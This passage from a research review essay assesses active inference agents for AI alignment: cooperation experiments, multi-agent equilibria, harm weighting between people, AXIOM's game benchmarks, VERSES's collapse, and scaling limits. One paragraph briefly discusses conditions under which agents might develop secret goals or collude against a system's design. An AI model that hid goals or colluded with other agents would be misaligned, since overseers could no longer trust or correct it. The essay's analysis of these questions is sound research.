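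Unconditional concern left the agent open to exploitation. When an agent with λ = 0.6 met one with λ = 0, it kept cooperating while the other defected, and earned 4.99 fewer points per round than its partner. Under the game's payoffs, cooperating with a partner that defects loses the agent 1 point and gives the partner 4, so it is worthwhile for any λ above 0.2. Cooperating with a partner that also cooperates loses the agent 2 points and gives the partner 3, so it requires a λ above 0.4. The agent is therefore more willing to cooperate with a partner that exploits it than with one that does not.

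In a separate test against a partner that always defected, the agent predicted the defections almost perfectly but still cooperated and earned nothing. Planning ahead helped only when the partner responded to how the agent treated it. Against a partner that copied the agent's last move, an agent with λ = 0.3 cooperated 47 per cent of the time when it planned one step ahead and 95 per cent when it planned two. Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting λ fall when a partner does not reciprocate, but have not yet implemented this here.

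The more serious gap for an assistant is that the agents did not have to learn what their partners wanted. They calculated both sides' outcomes from the table of points, not from a preference distribution. Neither experiment involved people or tested whether an active inference agent can infer unfamiliar preferences and then serve them.

### From one person to a group

Some proponents would design the whole network of people and machines instead of a single helpful agent. In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022) imagine a network in which people and AI systems share parts of their generative models. They compare it to a group of friends in a dark room with an elephant. One person could identify the animal by feeling its tail, legs and trunk in turn, but six people who tell each other what they feel will identify it faster, as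 long as they all know what a trunk is. The AI systems in this network would be curious about people and ask them questions.

Sharing a model also makes everyone easier to predict, which Friston and colleagues regard as a natural result of agents gathering evidence for their models. They warn that this can lead to "pathologies of alignment", such as the loss of a healthy diversity of views. Their network is meant to protect people's individuality, on the grounds that each person knows something nobody else does. This aim conflicts with mutual predictability, since people and machines can come to predict each other because the machines adapt to the people or because the people become more uniform, and either change lowers surprise. Friston and colleagues cite work in which agents that preferred certain partners ended up in echo chambers.

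*Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) gives the group-level idea a mathematical form. Each agent in the model minimises a free energy that measures how far its beliefs about the future are from its preferences. The equilibria extend the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Da Costa and colleagues say this extension covers agents with limited rationality, and see it as a route to alignment that does not require agents to understand each other. Gut bacteria, for instance, are broadly aligned with their host without understanding what the host wants.

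But an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it, so someone still has to design the incentives. In the prisoner's dilemma, two selfish agents settle on 1 point each when they could have had 3. Hyland and colleagues study cooperation by comparing their equilibria with what the agents would do if they minimised free energy jointly. Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2024), in *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, found that when each agent minimises its own expected free energy, the agents don't necessarily minimise the group's total.

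The essay *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI* argues that agents would have no reason to develop secret goals if they stored their beliefs explicitly and their success depended only on those beliefs. Agents could then collude only if the system's design were not a stable equilibrium, and the essay leaves open whether a stable design exists. *Dream of Being*, a 2022 paper by Safron, Sheikhbahaee and colleagues, instead proposes solving alignment problems through the agent's upbringing, using "socioemotional value learning". This would address where an agent's concern for others comes from, a question that Albarracin and colleagues leave open.

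### Whose preferences prevail?

For a robot that serves several people, Da Costa and colleagues replace one person's harm in the First Law formula with a list of everyone's harm. The designer then has to choose a preference distribution over the whole list. One option they mention is to give each person the same distribution and multiply these distributions together, which treats everyone equally and independently. They call this choice a complex ethical and societal question and leave it to others.

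Even if a robot treats two residents equally, its designer must still decide how to weigh harm to one against harm to the other. Suppose the robot can give one resident exactly what she wants, causing her no harm and the other 3 nats, or choose a compromise that causes each of them 2 nats. If preferred probabilities fall with harm h in proportion to exp(−h), only total harm matters, so the robot favours one resident (3 against 4). If they fall in proportion to exp(−h²), large harms count for more, so the robot compromises (8 against 9). Philosophers have long argued over whether to minimise total harm or share it out, and the designer settles that question for the robot by choosing the function.

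The definition of harm also favours people with rigid expectations. Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat, and the robot controls the heating and minimises their total harm. Ana's expected temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 18 degrees and a standard deviation of 1, while Ben's has a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of 3. The robot will set the heating to 18.6 degrees rather than the midpoint of 21, where Ana's harm would be 4.5 nats above its minimum and Ben's only 0.5.

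This might be fair if Ana really suffers more from the heat, but she may just have lived in the same cold flat for years while Ben has moved around and learned to expect variety. Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because behaviour reveals how a person ranks options but not how their rewards compare with another person's. *Equality and Freedom as Uncertainty in Groups* (Hoey, 2021) studies groups in which each member tries to align both with the group and with their own model, and shows how this can lead to equilibria. In the flat, Ben might eventually learn to expect 18.6 degrees. His harm would then fall, and the robot would record the arrangement as a success.

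## How well have active inference agents performed?

Akgül, Baykal and colleagues write in *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) that active inference "has not delivered major practical gains" in the most advanced reinforcement learning. But active inference agents have outscored well-known reinforcement learning agents on two sets of small tasks: ten simple video games in 2025 and four control problems in 2026. In both cases, the active inference agent took its goals from the same reward as its competitors.

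### From grid worlds to neural networks

For years, researchers tested active inference on problems small enough to write out by hand. Sajid, Ball, Parr and Friston used a simulated frozen lake with nine squares in 2019, and Torresan and colleagues were still using a nine-square grid in 2025. At this size, an agent can list and score every policy. Such tests can confirm that the mathematics works as intended, but a reinforcement learning agent behaved much like the active inference agent on the frozen lake.

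Around 2020, several groups replaced the hand-written tables with neural networks. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, review the resulting deep active inference agents, most of which gave up part of the standard design:

- Some agents did not score future plans at all. They trained a network to choose actions using the free energy of past observations.
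- Others trained one network to estimate expected free energy and another to choose actions, instead of planning step by step. Mazzaglia and colleagues' 2021 agent had an image of the goal as its preference and no information gain term.
- Fountas and colleagues' 2020 agent did plan, by searching a tree of possible actions with help from a network that had learned its habits. It used the reward as its preference.
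- Tschantz and colleagues' agent planned with continuous actions, such as how hard to push. It used the free energy of the expected future, which Millidge and colleagues had proposed as a replacement for G.

*Deconstructing Deep Active Inference* builds an active inference agent in stages, starting with a network that compresses its input and then adding a model of how hidden states change. This approach is useful because the designs of these agents differ so much that a good result for one is weak evidence about the others.

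In *From pixels to planning* (2024), Friston, Heins and colleagues tried another way to scale up, learning a layered model of a dataset from scratch using only discrete states. In *AXIOM* (2025), Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues also used a model that grows as it learns, but gave the agent built-in knowledge about objects and how they move.

### How AXIOM learns and plans

AXIOM learns to play a video game from the pixels on the screen. Heins and colleagues developed it largely at VERSES, the main company behind active inference. It uses mixture models instead of neural networks. A mixture model describes data as coming from several clusters, each with its own typical values and spread. For example, a mixture model of the weights of cats and horses would have one cluster for each animal.

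AXIOM combines four of these models:

- Objects: the slot mixture model treats each pixel as a colour and a position, and groups the pixels into at most 32 objects. Each object has a position, a colour, a width and a height.
- Types: the identity mixture model sorts objects into at most 32 types by colour and shape. What the agent learns about one car then applies to every similar car.
- Motion: the transition mixture model holds up to 500 patterns of movement, such as falling or sliding. Each pattern is a linear rule that calculates an object's next state from its present one, and any object can use any pattern.
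- Interactions: the recurrent mixture model holds up to 5,000 clusters, each of which describes a kind of situation. A cluster covers an object's type, position and speed, the type and distance of the nearest other object, the agent's action, the reward, and the pattern of movement that followed.

Suppose a ball is falling towards a paddle. The object model finds both in the frame, and the type model identifies them. The interaction model then matches this situation to clusters in which a ball was moving down close to a paddle. In those situations the ball usually then moved upwards, so AXIOM predicts a bounce, and the motion model calculates the ball's next position. If the ball is at the bottom of the screen with no paddle nearby, the matching clusters predict the loss of a point.

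The models grow during play. When new data arrive, AXIOM checks how well its existing clusters explain them. If even the best match falls below a threshold, it creates a new cluster. It updates its beliefs after every frame and does not need to store old frames for retraining.

If the interaction model only grew, the agent would end up with thousands of separate memories, so every 500 frames AXIOM tries to merge similar clusters in it. It keeps a merger if the simpler model accounts for the reward and the next pattern of movement at least as well as before. For example, the agent may have stored a separate cluster for each place along the bottom of the screen where it missed the ball. By merging these clusters, it learns that missing the ball anywhere along the bottom loses a point.

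To choose an action, AXIOM considers 512 plans of 32 actions each. About half are random, and most of the rest resemble plans that scored well at the previous step. It simulates each plan three times and carries out the first action of the best one, then plans again. The score of a plan is

score = Σ 0.99^τ × ( predicted reward + 0.1 × information gain )

where τ counts the steps into the future. Information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about interactions between objects. In this version, a higher score is better.

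### The results on Gameworld 10k

Heins and colleagues also built the test, Gameworld 10k, with help from a large language model. It consists of ten arcade-style games made of single-coloured shapes. The agent gains 1 point for each success and loses 1 for each failure. Its score is the total over the 10,000 steps it has to learn and play, so mistakes made while learning count.

The researchers compared AXIOM with two reinforcement learning agents known for learning from little data. BBF learns which actions pay off without modelling the world, while DreamerV3 uses neural networks to learn a world model. Each agent played every game with ten random seeds, which set the random choices in a run. The table gives the average total and the standard deviation, which measures the spread between runs:

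| Game | Task | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | Fly between pipes | −90 ± 19 | −90 ± 5 | −114 ± 20 | −71 ± 16 |
| Bounce | Beat an opponent at Pong | 27 ± 13 | −1 ± 15 | 14 ± 16 | 8 ± 19 |
| Cross | Cross a busy road | −68 ± 36 | −48 ± 7 | −27 ± 8 | −7 ± 3 |
| Drive | Avoid other cars | −49 ± 4 | −37 ± 6 | −45 ± 6 | −32 ± 2 |
| Explode | Catch falling bombs | 180 ± 30 | 101 ± 13 | 35 ± 59 | 190 ± 16 |
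| Fruits | Catch fruit, avoid rocks | 182 ± 21 | 86 ± 15 | 60 ± 7 | 200 ± 20 |
| Gold | Collect coins, avoid dogs | 190 ± 18 | −26 ± 12 | −21 ± 10 | 207 ± 17 |
| Hunt | Collect items, avoid obstacles | 206 ± 20 | 4 ± 12 | 6 ± 9 | 216 ± 11 |
| Impact | Break bricks with a ball | 189 ± 45 | 122 ± 20 | 168 ± 83 | 181 ± 72 |
| Jump | Jump over obstacles | −55 ± 9 | −96 ± 17 | −55 ± 17 | −43 ± 26 |

The full AXIOM agent had a higher average score than both competitors on six games. It won clearly on Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt, finishing at least 79 points ahead, but its lead over DreamerV3 on Bounce and Impact was smaller than the spread between runs. It tied with the better competitor on Aviate and Jump. It trailed both on Cross and Drive, although Heins and colleagues write that its average was higher or on par in every game.

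The limit of 10,000 steps accounts for some of this lead. When Heins and colleagues gave the competitors 100,000 steps, BBF eventually matched AXIOM's 10,000-step performance on Hunt, while DreamerV3 still made no measurable progress there. On Gold, both competitors improved but levelled off below AXIOM. AXIOM's advantage is therefore mainly its learning speed, which matters where data are scarce or mistakes have serious consequences.

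AXIOM is also much smaller. It ended with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, depending on the game, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Updating its model took 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3. But AXIOM spent another 252 to 534 milliseconds per step on planning, which BBF does not do. AXIOM's timings add up to 45 to 92 minutes for 10,000 steps, although the researchers put a full run at about 30 minutes for both AXIOM and BBF.

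AXIOM has an important advantage in this comparison because its built-in knowledge suits these games. It assumes that the screen contains compact, single-coloured objects, which move in simple patterns and are each affected mainly by their nearest neighbour. BBF and DreamerV3 have to learn these regularities from the pixels. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered this knowledge by hand, and leave more complex games such as Atari titles and Minecraft for future work.

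They also tested the agents' response to changes in the games by altering either the shape or the colour of every object halfway through. AXIOM coped well with new shapes. New colours often lowered its score for a while, because it classified the recoloured objects as new types and had to relearn how they behaved. BBF seemed unaffected by either change, perhaps because it had not yet learned much that the change could disrupt.

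Merging clusters was crucial in games where the player moves freely around the screen. Without it, AXIOM's average fell from 190 to 45 on Gold and from 206 to 48 on Hunt, because the agent then had to learn separately at each location that coins are good and dogs are bad.

### What information gain did in these games

AXIOM's preferences are the game's reward, so giving it a different goal would mean changing how the game awards points. Its results therefore do not test whether people can write safe goals into a preference distribution.

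Without information gain, AXIOM is an ordinary reward maximiser with an unusual world model. This version had a higher average score than the full agent on eight of the ten games, all except Bounce and Impact. The improvement exceeds the spread between runs only on Cross and Drive, so several of the other differences may be due to chance. The averages across all ten games sum to 712 points with information gain and 849 without it. The reward maximiser also beat BBF and DreamerV3 on every game except Bounce.

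The part of AXIOM's planner that distinguishes active inference from reward maximisation usually did not help. AXIOM's success therefore comes mostly from its world model, which a reinforcement learning agent could use just as well.

Heins and colleagues explain that a collision is highly informative early on, because the agent does not yet know what a collision will do, so information gain encourages it to collide with things several times. On Cross, a player hit by a car loses a point and returns to the start. Ignoring the discount for later steps, a weight of 0.1 on information gain means the agent will accept losing one point in return for ten nats of information.

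Merging made this worse. Once AXIOM had merged its experiences of moving up the road safely, it expected little new information from any of them. It still expected to learn from cars of different colours, so it sought them out. When the researchers turned merging off, each part of the road counted as a separate experience, which gave the agent a reason to visit the top of the screen. Its average rose from −68 to −34. What a curious agent explores depends on how its model divides up the world, which a designer may not be able to foresee.

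The version without information gain had the best average score on Cross, −7, but it did not learn to cross the road and stopped trying after a few collisions. An agent that never left the pavement would presumably have scored about zero, better than any of the averages in the table.

Information-seeking, which proponents often present as a form of caution, made the agent step in front of cars on Cross, while the reward maximiser stayed out of the road. The designer could have reduced the problem by deducting more points for collisions or by lowering the information-seeking weight of 0.1. But this weight is the kind of hand-set exploration bonus that Da Costa and colleagues said active inference would make unnecessary.

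There is also a discrepancy in how the paper presents the term. The main text gives the quantity to minimise as

Σ −( ln p(reward) − information gain )

Multiplying out the minus sign gives −ln p(reward) + information gain, so a plan from which the agent learns more would score worse. The planning algorithm in the appendix instead adds information gain to predicted reward, as in the score given earlier. The agent's attraction to collisions is consistent with that algorithm, so the printed equation probably has a sign error.

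### An outside check

In *Verses' AXIOM*, Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal (2025) reran AXIOM and DreamerV3 on all ten games, with ten seeds each, but did not include BBF. Deshpande and Chauhan worked for the consultancy Soothsayer Analytics, but Agrawal was a research assistant at VERSES, so the check was not fully independent.

AXIOM's averages came within five points of the published ones on every game. DreamerV3 varied more, and this time it led on Cross, Drive and Impact. On Impact it averaged 204 to AXIOM's 188, a difference well within the spread between runs. AXIOM again led by a wide margin on Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt.

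The re-run confirms that the program produces the scores its developers reported. Because it used the same games, it does not show whether AXIOM would do as well on games designed by other people. On some games, AXIOM ran more slowly in the re-run than the original timings suggested. It took from 305 milliseconds per step on Impact to 857 on Cross, or about 51 to 143 minutes for a full run, but DreamerV3 took longer on every game.

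### Company claims and robots

VERSES summarised the Gameworld results with a single normalised score, 0.77 for AXIOM and 0.48 for DreamerV3, and advertised this as 60 per cent better gameplay. This average does not show which games AXIOM lost. VERSES (2025) wrote in a year-end newsletter that AXIOM had beaten "Google's top AI". DreamerV3 is a research agent first published in 2023, not one of Google's leading language models, and beating it at ten simple games does not show how AXIOM compares with those models.

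In the same newsletter, VERSES says its commercial product, Genius, outperformed leading AI algorithms at the code-breaking game Mastermind in January 2025 and the Chinese language model DeepSeek R1 a month later. It gives no scores. Mastermind is easy for a specialised program. The standard version uses four pegs in six possible colours, which allows only 1,296 codes, so a short program can list them all and cross out those that each answer rules out. A language model that has to reason in words has no such list unless it writes a program to make one. A win would show that a method suited to the game beats a general-purpose model, but it would be little evidence of general ability.

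VERSES's *Active Inference Research* page claims that the company's system outperformed others on Habitat, Meta's simulator for household robots, without pre-training. This would be valuable because collecting training data for robots is slow and expensive. But AXIOM's results show how much an agent can gain from knowledge its designers build in, so a fair comparison would need to count that knowledge as well as the training data.

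Nguyen and colleagues' robot agent, which mastered most of its simulated tasks, likewise depended on demonstrations and a reward that people supplied.

### The end of AI research at VERSES

VERSES launched Genius in April 2025. By the end of that year, it was working with a few "lighthouse" customers, including one in finance, and said it had reduced its internal costs. On 10 February 2026, the founders Gabriel René and Dan Mapes resigned from the company and its board. VERSES's *David T. Scott Appointed Interim CEO, Succeeding Gabriel René* (2026) attributes both resignations to personal reasons. The chief accounting officer left as well.

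On 18 June, VERSES (2026) announced that it would end its AI research and development and look for other business opportunities. It cited its limited capital, conditions in the capital markets, the state of its product, and the time it would need to earn revenue. Scott said the company had spent four months trying to raise money, merge with a partner or sell assets, without success.

Friston resigned as chief science officer. The chief operating officer and the chief technology officer also resigned, after disagreements with the board over issues including unpaid wages. The announcement mentions a workforce restructuring to cut costs drastically, but not the number of job losses.

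The collapse shows that VERSES could not turn active inference into enough revenue before its money ran out. The company cited the state of its product as a reason, which is some evidence that moving from simple games to customers' problems was harder than its publicity suggested. The collapse is weak evidence about the method itself, because companies with sound technology often fail through poor management, bad timing or a lack of investors, and none of the reasons VERSES gave was a failed experiment. AXIOM's scores do not depend on the company's survival, and its developers published the code, so other groups can still test and extend it.

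### Results in 2026

Other groups have continued to combine active inference with reinforcement learning. Akgül and colleagues argue that earlier attempts mostly rediscovered familiar ways of rewarding exploration. They started instead from distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the whole range of total rewards an action might lead to, not just the average. Their method, DAIF, adds a step that groups similar situations, so the agent can apply what it learns in one to the others. They report substantial improvements on a broad range of control tasks.

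DAIF is derived from active inference but lacks much of what distinguishes active inference agents. In Akgül and colleagues' derivation, a distribution of desired states serves as the reward. Their simplified objective combines predicting what will happen, reaching desired states, and keeping the agent's choice of actions varied. They note that the last two amount to a known form of reinforcement learning. The objective has no separate term for information gain. If DAIF performs well, this supports active inference as a source of ideas for better reinforcement learning, but not the claims that active inference agents have safer goals.

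In November 2026, Nuijten and de Vries instead kept the information terms. Their agent uses neural networks to learn a model of its environment from scratch, then searches for the plan with the best expected free energy. It has no separate network for choosing actions.

A planner of this kind needs to know how uncertain its model is, which ordinary neural networks estimate badly. Nuijten and de Vries solved this by treating only the last layer of each network as uncertain. The information gain about how the world changes then has a simple formula:

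information gain = (d / 2) × ln(1 + u)

Here d is the number of dimensions of the hidden state, and u measures how unfamiliar a state and action are, given the data so far. If d is 3, an action with u = 0.1 has an information gain of 0.14 nats, while a more familiar one with u = 0.01 has a gain of 0.015. The agent therefore tends to try actions it has not tried before, and this tendency fades as it learns.

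The agent was tested on four standard problems: swinging up a pendulum and balancing it, driving an underpowered car up a hill (mountain car), swinging the tip of a two-part arm above a line (acrobot), and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. In each problem, the reward is the same everywhere except near the goal, so it gives no guidance until the agent has found the goal.

The agent had ten episodes of 300 to 500 steps to learn each problem. The table shows how much of the tenth episode each agent spent at the goal, averaged over ten seeds:

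| Problem | Full agent | Without information gain | PETS with exploration bonus | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| Mountain car | 38% | 0% | 33% | 32% |
| Acrobot | 21% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| Cart-pole | 89% | 89% | 42% | 5% |

PETS, a reinforcement learning agent that also plans with a learned model, was the strongest competitor. The researchers chose the best exploration bonus for it on each problem but kept their own agent's settings the same throughout. Two other reinforcement learning agents, MBPO and SAC, did worse than this version of PETS on all four problems.

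The full agent clearly outperformed its competitors on the pendulum and the cart-pole, but its lead was smaller on the acrobot. The mountain car results are weak evidence because a random policy did nearly as well. The researchers had planned to count successful episodes, but changed the measure after the runs because random actions met their criterion for success in most acrobot episodes. Under the original measure, the agent's lead over PETS with a bonus is statistically significant on the mountain car but not on the acrobot.

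Two features of the test may have hurt the competitors' performance. Nuijten and de Vries gave PETS much smaller networks than the published version uses, to match the size of their own networks. As they point out, SAC usually needs far more than the 3,000 to 5,000 steps available in this test.

The comparison with a version of the agent that lacked information gain is more informative. On three of the four problems, that version never reached the goal in its tenth episode. Every plan it could simulate earned the same reward, so it had no basis for choosing one that left the starting point. The cart-pole was the exception because even random movements often swing the light pole upright, so the agent can find the goal by accident.

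Information gain was essential on these problems but harmful in many of AXIOM's games because the penalties for mistakes differ. The pendulum agent can find the reward only by exploring and loses nothing by trying a useless movement, whereas the agent in Cross loses a point for every collision. The deployments that worry safety researchers are more like Cross, because an agent's experiments can do harm.

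Nuijten and de Vries call their results a proof of concept and do not claim that the method scales. Their agent receives the reward function from its designers and converts it into a preference, whereas AXIOM has to learn during play which situations earn or lose points. When they placed walls close to the cart on its track in a further test, no agent, including theirs, succeeded with any of six seeds, because the learned model could not represent the sudden stop when the cart hits a wall.

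## Can active inference scale as deep learning has and stay readable?

Nuijten and de Vries tested their agent on a pendulum, a car and a pole, each of which takes only a handful of numbers to describe at any moment. A household robot or an office assistant has to keep track of far more. The amount of calculation an active inference agent must do grows very quickly with the size of the problem, and every known way of limiting that growth sacrifices something, often the readable model that proponents count among the framework's safety benefits.

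### Where the cost comes from

The number of possible policies multiplies with each step an agent looks ahead. With four possible actions at each step, there are about a million policies for ten steps. If scoring one policy took a thousandth of a second, the agent would need about 17 minutes to plan ten steps and 35 years to plan 20.

The number of possible states also grows exponentially with the number of objects. If a robot tracks five objects, each of which can be in any of ten places, there are 100,000 possible arrangements. The table B, which describes how actions change states, then needs ten billion numbers for each action, and a sixth object would multiply this by 100. If the designer assumes that the objects move independently, five small tables with 500 numbers in total can replace the large one, but the model can then no longer represent that a cup moves when someone carries its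 tray.

The same shortcut distorts beliefs. Suppose the robot knows that a wallet and a set of keys are together, either in the kitchen or in the hall. If it stores a separate belief about each object, it gives each a 50 per cent chance of being in the kitchen but loses the information that they are together. When it finds the keys in the kitchen, its belief about the wallet stays at 50 per cent.

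According to *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026), exact inference is intractable in large state spaces, so agents have to approximate. Exact updates are easy to compute only for a few simple distributions. A bell curve can describe the robot's belief about a ball rolling at a steady speed, before and after each update. But if the ball might bounce off a table leg, the belief has two peaks, and no single bell curve fits it.

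Nuijten and de Vries encounter this problem after the first step of every plan, so their agent averages over 16 simulated futures instead. The noise in that average has a standard deviation of 1.4 to 7.6 nats, which is more than the agent would gain by refining its plan further.

Someone also has to decide which objects the model contains, how many places it has, and what can affect what. Nuijten and de Vries write that, before their own study, agents that planned with expected free energy had explored only in models whose structure people had supplied.

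### Searching fewer futures

Sophisticated inference replaces the list of fixed policies with a branching tree of actions and observations. The agent then no longer undervalues asking questions, but the full tree is even larger than the list. With four actions and three possible observations, each step has 12 branches, which gives 20,736 paths over four steps and 62 billion over ten.

The agent therefore has to leave most of the tree unexplored. *Branching time active inference* (Champion, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) presents a version that grows the tree step by step and concentrates on the branches that look promising. This kind of search can miss a branch that looks poor at first but leads to the best plan, or to a rare disaster that the agent ought to know about.

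*AXIOM* samples plans instead. Even a game with only two actions would have more than four billion possible 32-step plans, and the agent evaluates 512. Building on plans that scored well before helps when a partly successful plan already earns some reward. If only one plan in a million succeeds and the rest score equally badly, 512 random samples have about a 0.05 per cent chance of including a successful one.

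Backward induction, a form of dynamic programming, needs far less computation. On a grid of nine squares with four actions, a ten-step plan takes only 360 scores, one for each combination of square, action and step. Nuijten and colleagues list a planner that calculates expected free energy this way. But information gain depends on the agent's beliefs as well as its position. The agent may learn something on its first visit to a square but nothing on its second, so one score per combination is not enough for the full formula.

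### Passing messages

Nuijten and colleagues also object that engineers add these planners to the theory rather than derive them from it. If everything an agent does should follow from minimising variational free energy, its choice of policy should too. Their method represents the model as a factor graph, a network in which each variable connects only to the parts of the model that involve it. Each part sends its neighbours a short summary, or message, of what it implies about the variables they share.

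The reduction in computation can be huge. If an agent moves among nine squares for ten steps, and any square can follow any other, it could have taken any of about 3.5 billion routes. It can work out where it probably is now without listing them, by updating its belief one step at a time, because the previous step's belief already sums up everything before it. This takes fewer than a thousand multiplications altogether.

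Message passing gives the exact answer if the graph has no loops and the messages have a simple form. In other graphs, the messages may never settle, or may settle on a wrong answer. The group has not proved that its full planning method always settles.

### Learned structure and levels

A hierarchy reduces the number of policies an agent must compare by dividing a long plan into stages. An agent with four actions has about 4.3 billion possible policies over 16 steps. If an upper level chooses among four subgoals at each of four stages, and a lower level plans the four steps to each subgoal, the agent compares 256 policies at the upper level and 256 for each stage, or 1,280 in all. However, it can find only plans that pass through the subgoals, which a designer must specify or the agent must learn.

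*Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* combines hierarchical planning with successor representations, which also reduce the computation planning requires. A successor representation is a table of how often an agent can expect to visit each state later, given where it starts. Once the agent has the table, it can value every state for a new goal with one matrix multiplication instead of planning again. The table depends on how the agent behaved and how its surroundings were laid out during learning, so if someone locks a door, the agent has to relearn part of the table.

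An agent that learns its own hierarchy soon runs short of data at the upper levels. In 5,000 steps, a level whose decisions each last 20 steps makes 250 of them, and the level above it makes about 12. In preliminary tests by Nuijten and de Vries, a third level failed to learn within 100 episodes.

Learning the structure of a single level has worked better. AXIOM and Friston's arcade-game agent both did it, but only in small worlds, and AXIOM had the idea of an object built in.

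### How neural networks lead back to reinforcement learning

A neural network can replace much of this calculation. The agent feeds each observation into a network trained to output a belief, instead of searching for a good one every time. A second network can propose actions without simulating the future. Researchers call this amortised inference because the agent does the calculation once, during training, and then reuses the result. But such networks are often both wrong and confident on inputs unlike their training data.

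With each replacement, the agent comes to look more like one from model-based reinforcement learning, which also learns a model of the world and plans with it. Here is Nuijten and de Vries's agent beside PETS, its strongest competitor:

| Part | Active inference agent | PETS with exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Neural networks with an uncertain last layer | Five neural networks that can disagree |
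| Goal | Preference calculated from the reward | The same reward |
| Planning | Improves a plan by small adjustments in simulation | Samples plans in simulation and keeps the best |
| Exploration | Information gain about the model | Bonus where the five networks disagree |

Without the information terms, an active inference agent maximises expected reward. The terms act like a bonus, with a weight that depends on how sharp the agent's preferences are. Researchers do not agree on how to write these terms for neural agents, and *Deconstructing Deep Active Inference* calls this an open question.

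### An insider's assessment

Beren Millidge, who led the critique of expected free energy, began a PhD hoping that active inference would improve on reinforcement learning. In *A Retrospective on Active Inference* (2024), he describes scaling it up by replacing hand-written tables with neural networks, and getting results similar to those of deep reinforcement learning. He came to think the original aim was misguided, because scaling depends on the generative model, and anyone can use a neural network for that. In his view, the two frameworks are "essentially isomorphic", and active inference adds "no particular secret sauce" on practical tasks.

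He is also sceptical about clever inference methods, because representing distributions with a neural network and training it by brute force works in practice, so the finer points of Bayesian mathematics matter little. Still, he praises attempts to build structured models that allow more efficient inference, and thinks more principled methods may scale one day.

Millidge says his knowledge of the field runs to about 2021. The closest thing to a reply is a later system, AXIOM, which is the kind of structured model he hoped for. It learned simple games faster than two strong neural agents. But it usually scored higher without information gain, which supports his view that the advantage does not come from there.

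Nuijten and de Vries's results are harder to reconcile with his claim that information gain has no practical advantage over an ad hoc bonus. The best bonus weight for PETS was 10 on the pendulum, 1 on the mountain car, 0.1 on the acrobot and zero on the cart-pole, whereas their agent used one setting for all four. On the three problems where they varied the strength of its preferences, it succeeded with every random seed over a tenfold range. Engineers would have a good deal less tuning to do if this held on larger problems. Nuijten and de Vries expect it won't hold unchanged, because information gain grows with the number of dimensions in the model while the preference stays the same size.

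### Deep learning in late 2026

Deep learning has meanwhile moved on to much larger problems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the horizon on mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

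The exact figures depend on how long people take to do the tasks, which is hard to measure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, turning 27 hours into 62 or 12. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The most capable active inference agents, by comparison, play simple arcade games and balance poles.

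Software may be an unfair test for a theory about agents in unfamiliar surroundings. ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026, is much closer to what active inference is for. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but it isn't told the rules or the goal. It has to explore to work out how the game works and how to win, and it has to plan. A score of 100 per cent means the agent completed every level with no more actions than the human baseline, which is set by people playing the game for the first time.

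The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51 per cent at launch and 7.78 per cent in July, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 per cent when the surrounding software also preserved its internal reasoning between requests. In December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 per cent with notes only and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with preserved reasoning, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

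GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. AXIOM gets a reward signal and 10,000 steps to learn a game. The games are different, so the results are not directly comparable, but it is now hard to argue that large neural models are slow to learn a new environment.

### What smaller models still offer

The argument that active inference can learn from little data still holds, but for a narrower set of tasks. A language model has already trained on an enormous amount of text before it plays a new game, while AXIOM starts with a few hand-built assumptions about objects. The language model's head start could shrink on jobs unlike anything in its training data, which might include operating an unusual factory machine. None of these studies compared the two on such a job.

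Active inference has a clearer advantage in cost. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 testing GPT-6 Astra when it scored 62.7 per cent, and $19,000 when it scored 99.9 per cent. Language models are getting cheaper to run, though. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 75.56 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with a downloadable model that ran for nine hours on one graphics card, without internet access. That model started with 176 billion parameters, more than 100,000 times as many as AXIOM's largest, and is too big to run on a drone or a hearing aid. But a small system doesn't have to use active inference. Faisal mentions a neural model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on the older puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

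Supporters also point out that an active inference agent gives an estimate of how sure it is, which Millidge thinks could matter a great deal for safety. He thinks many feared failures, such as an agent pursuing a badly specified goal to extremes, come from missing or badly calibrated uncertainty. An agent is well calibrated if events it gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time.

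A probability from a formula is calibrated only if the model is roughly right. In Nuijten and de Vries's test with walls beside the cart, the collisions that their model could not represent made up 18 per cent of the data and 62 per cent of the error in the cart's predicted speed. Because the model assumes the same noise everywhere, it will tend to understate the uncertainty near the walls and overstate it in the middle of the track, so a robot with that fault would be overconfident when it was about to hit something.

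### The case for readable agents

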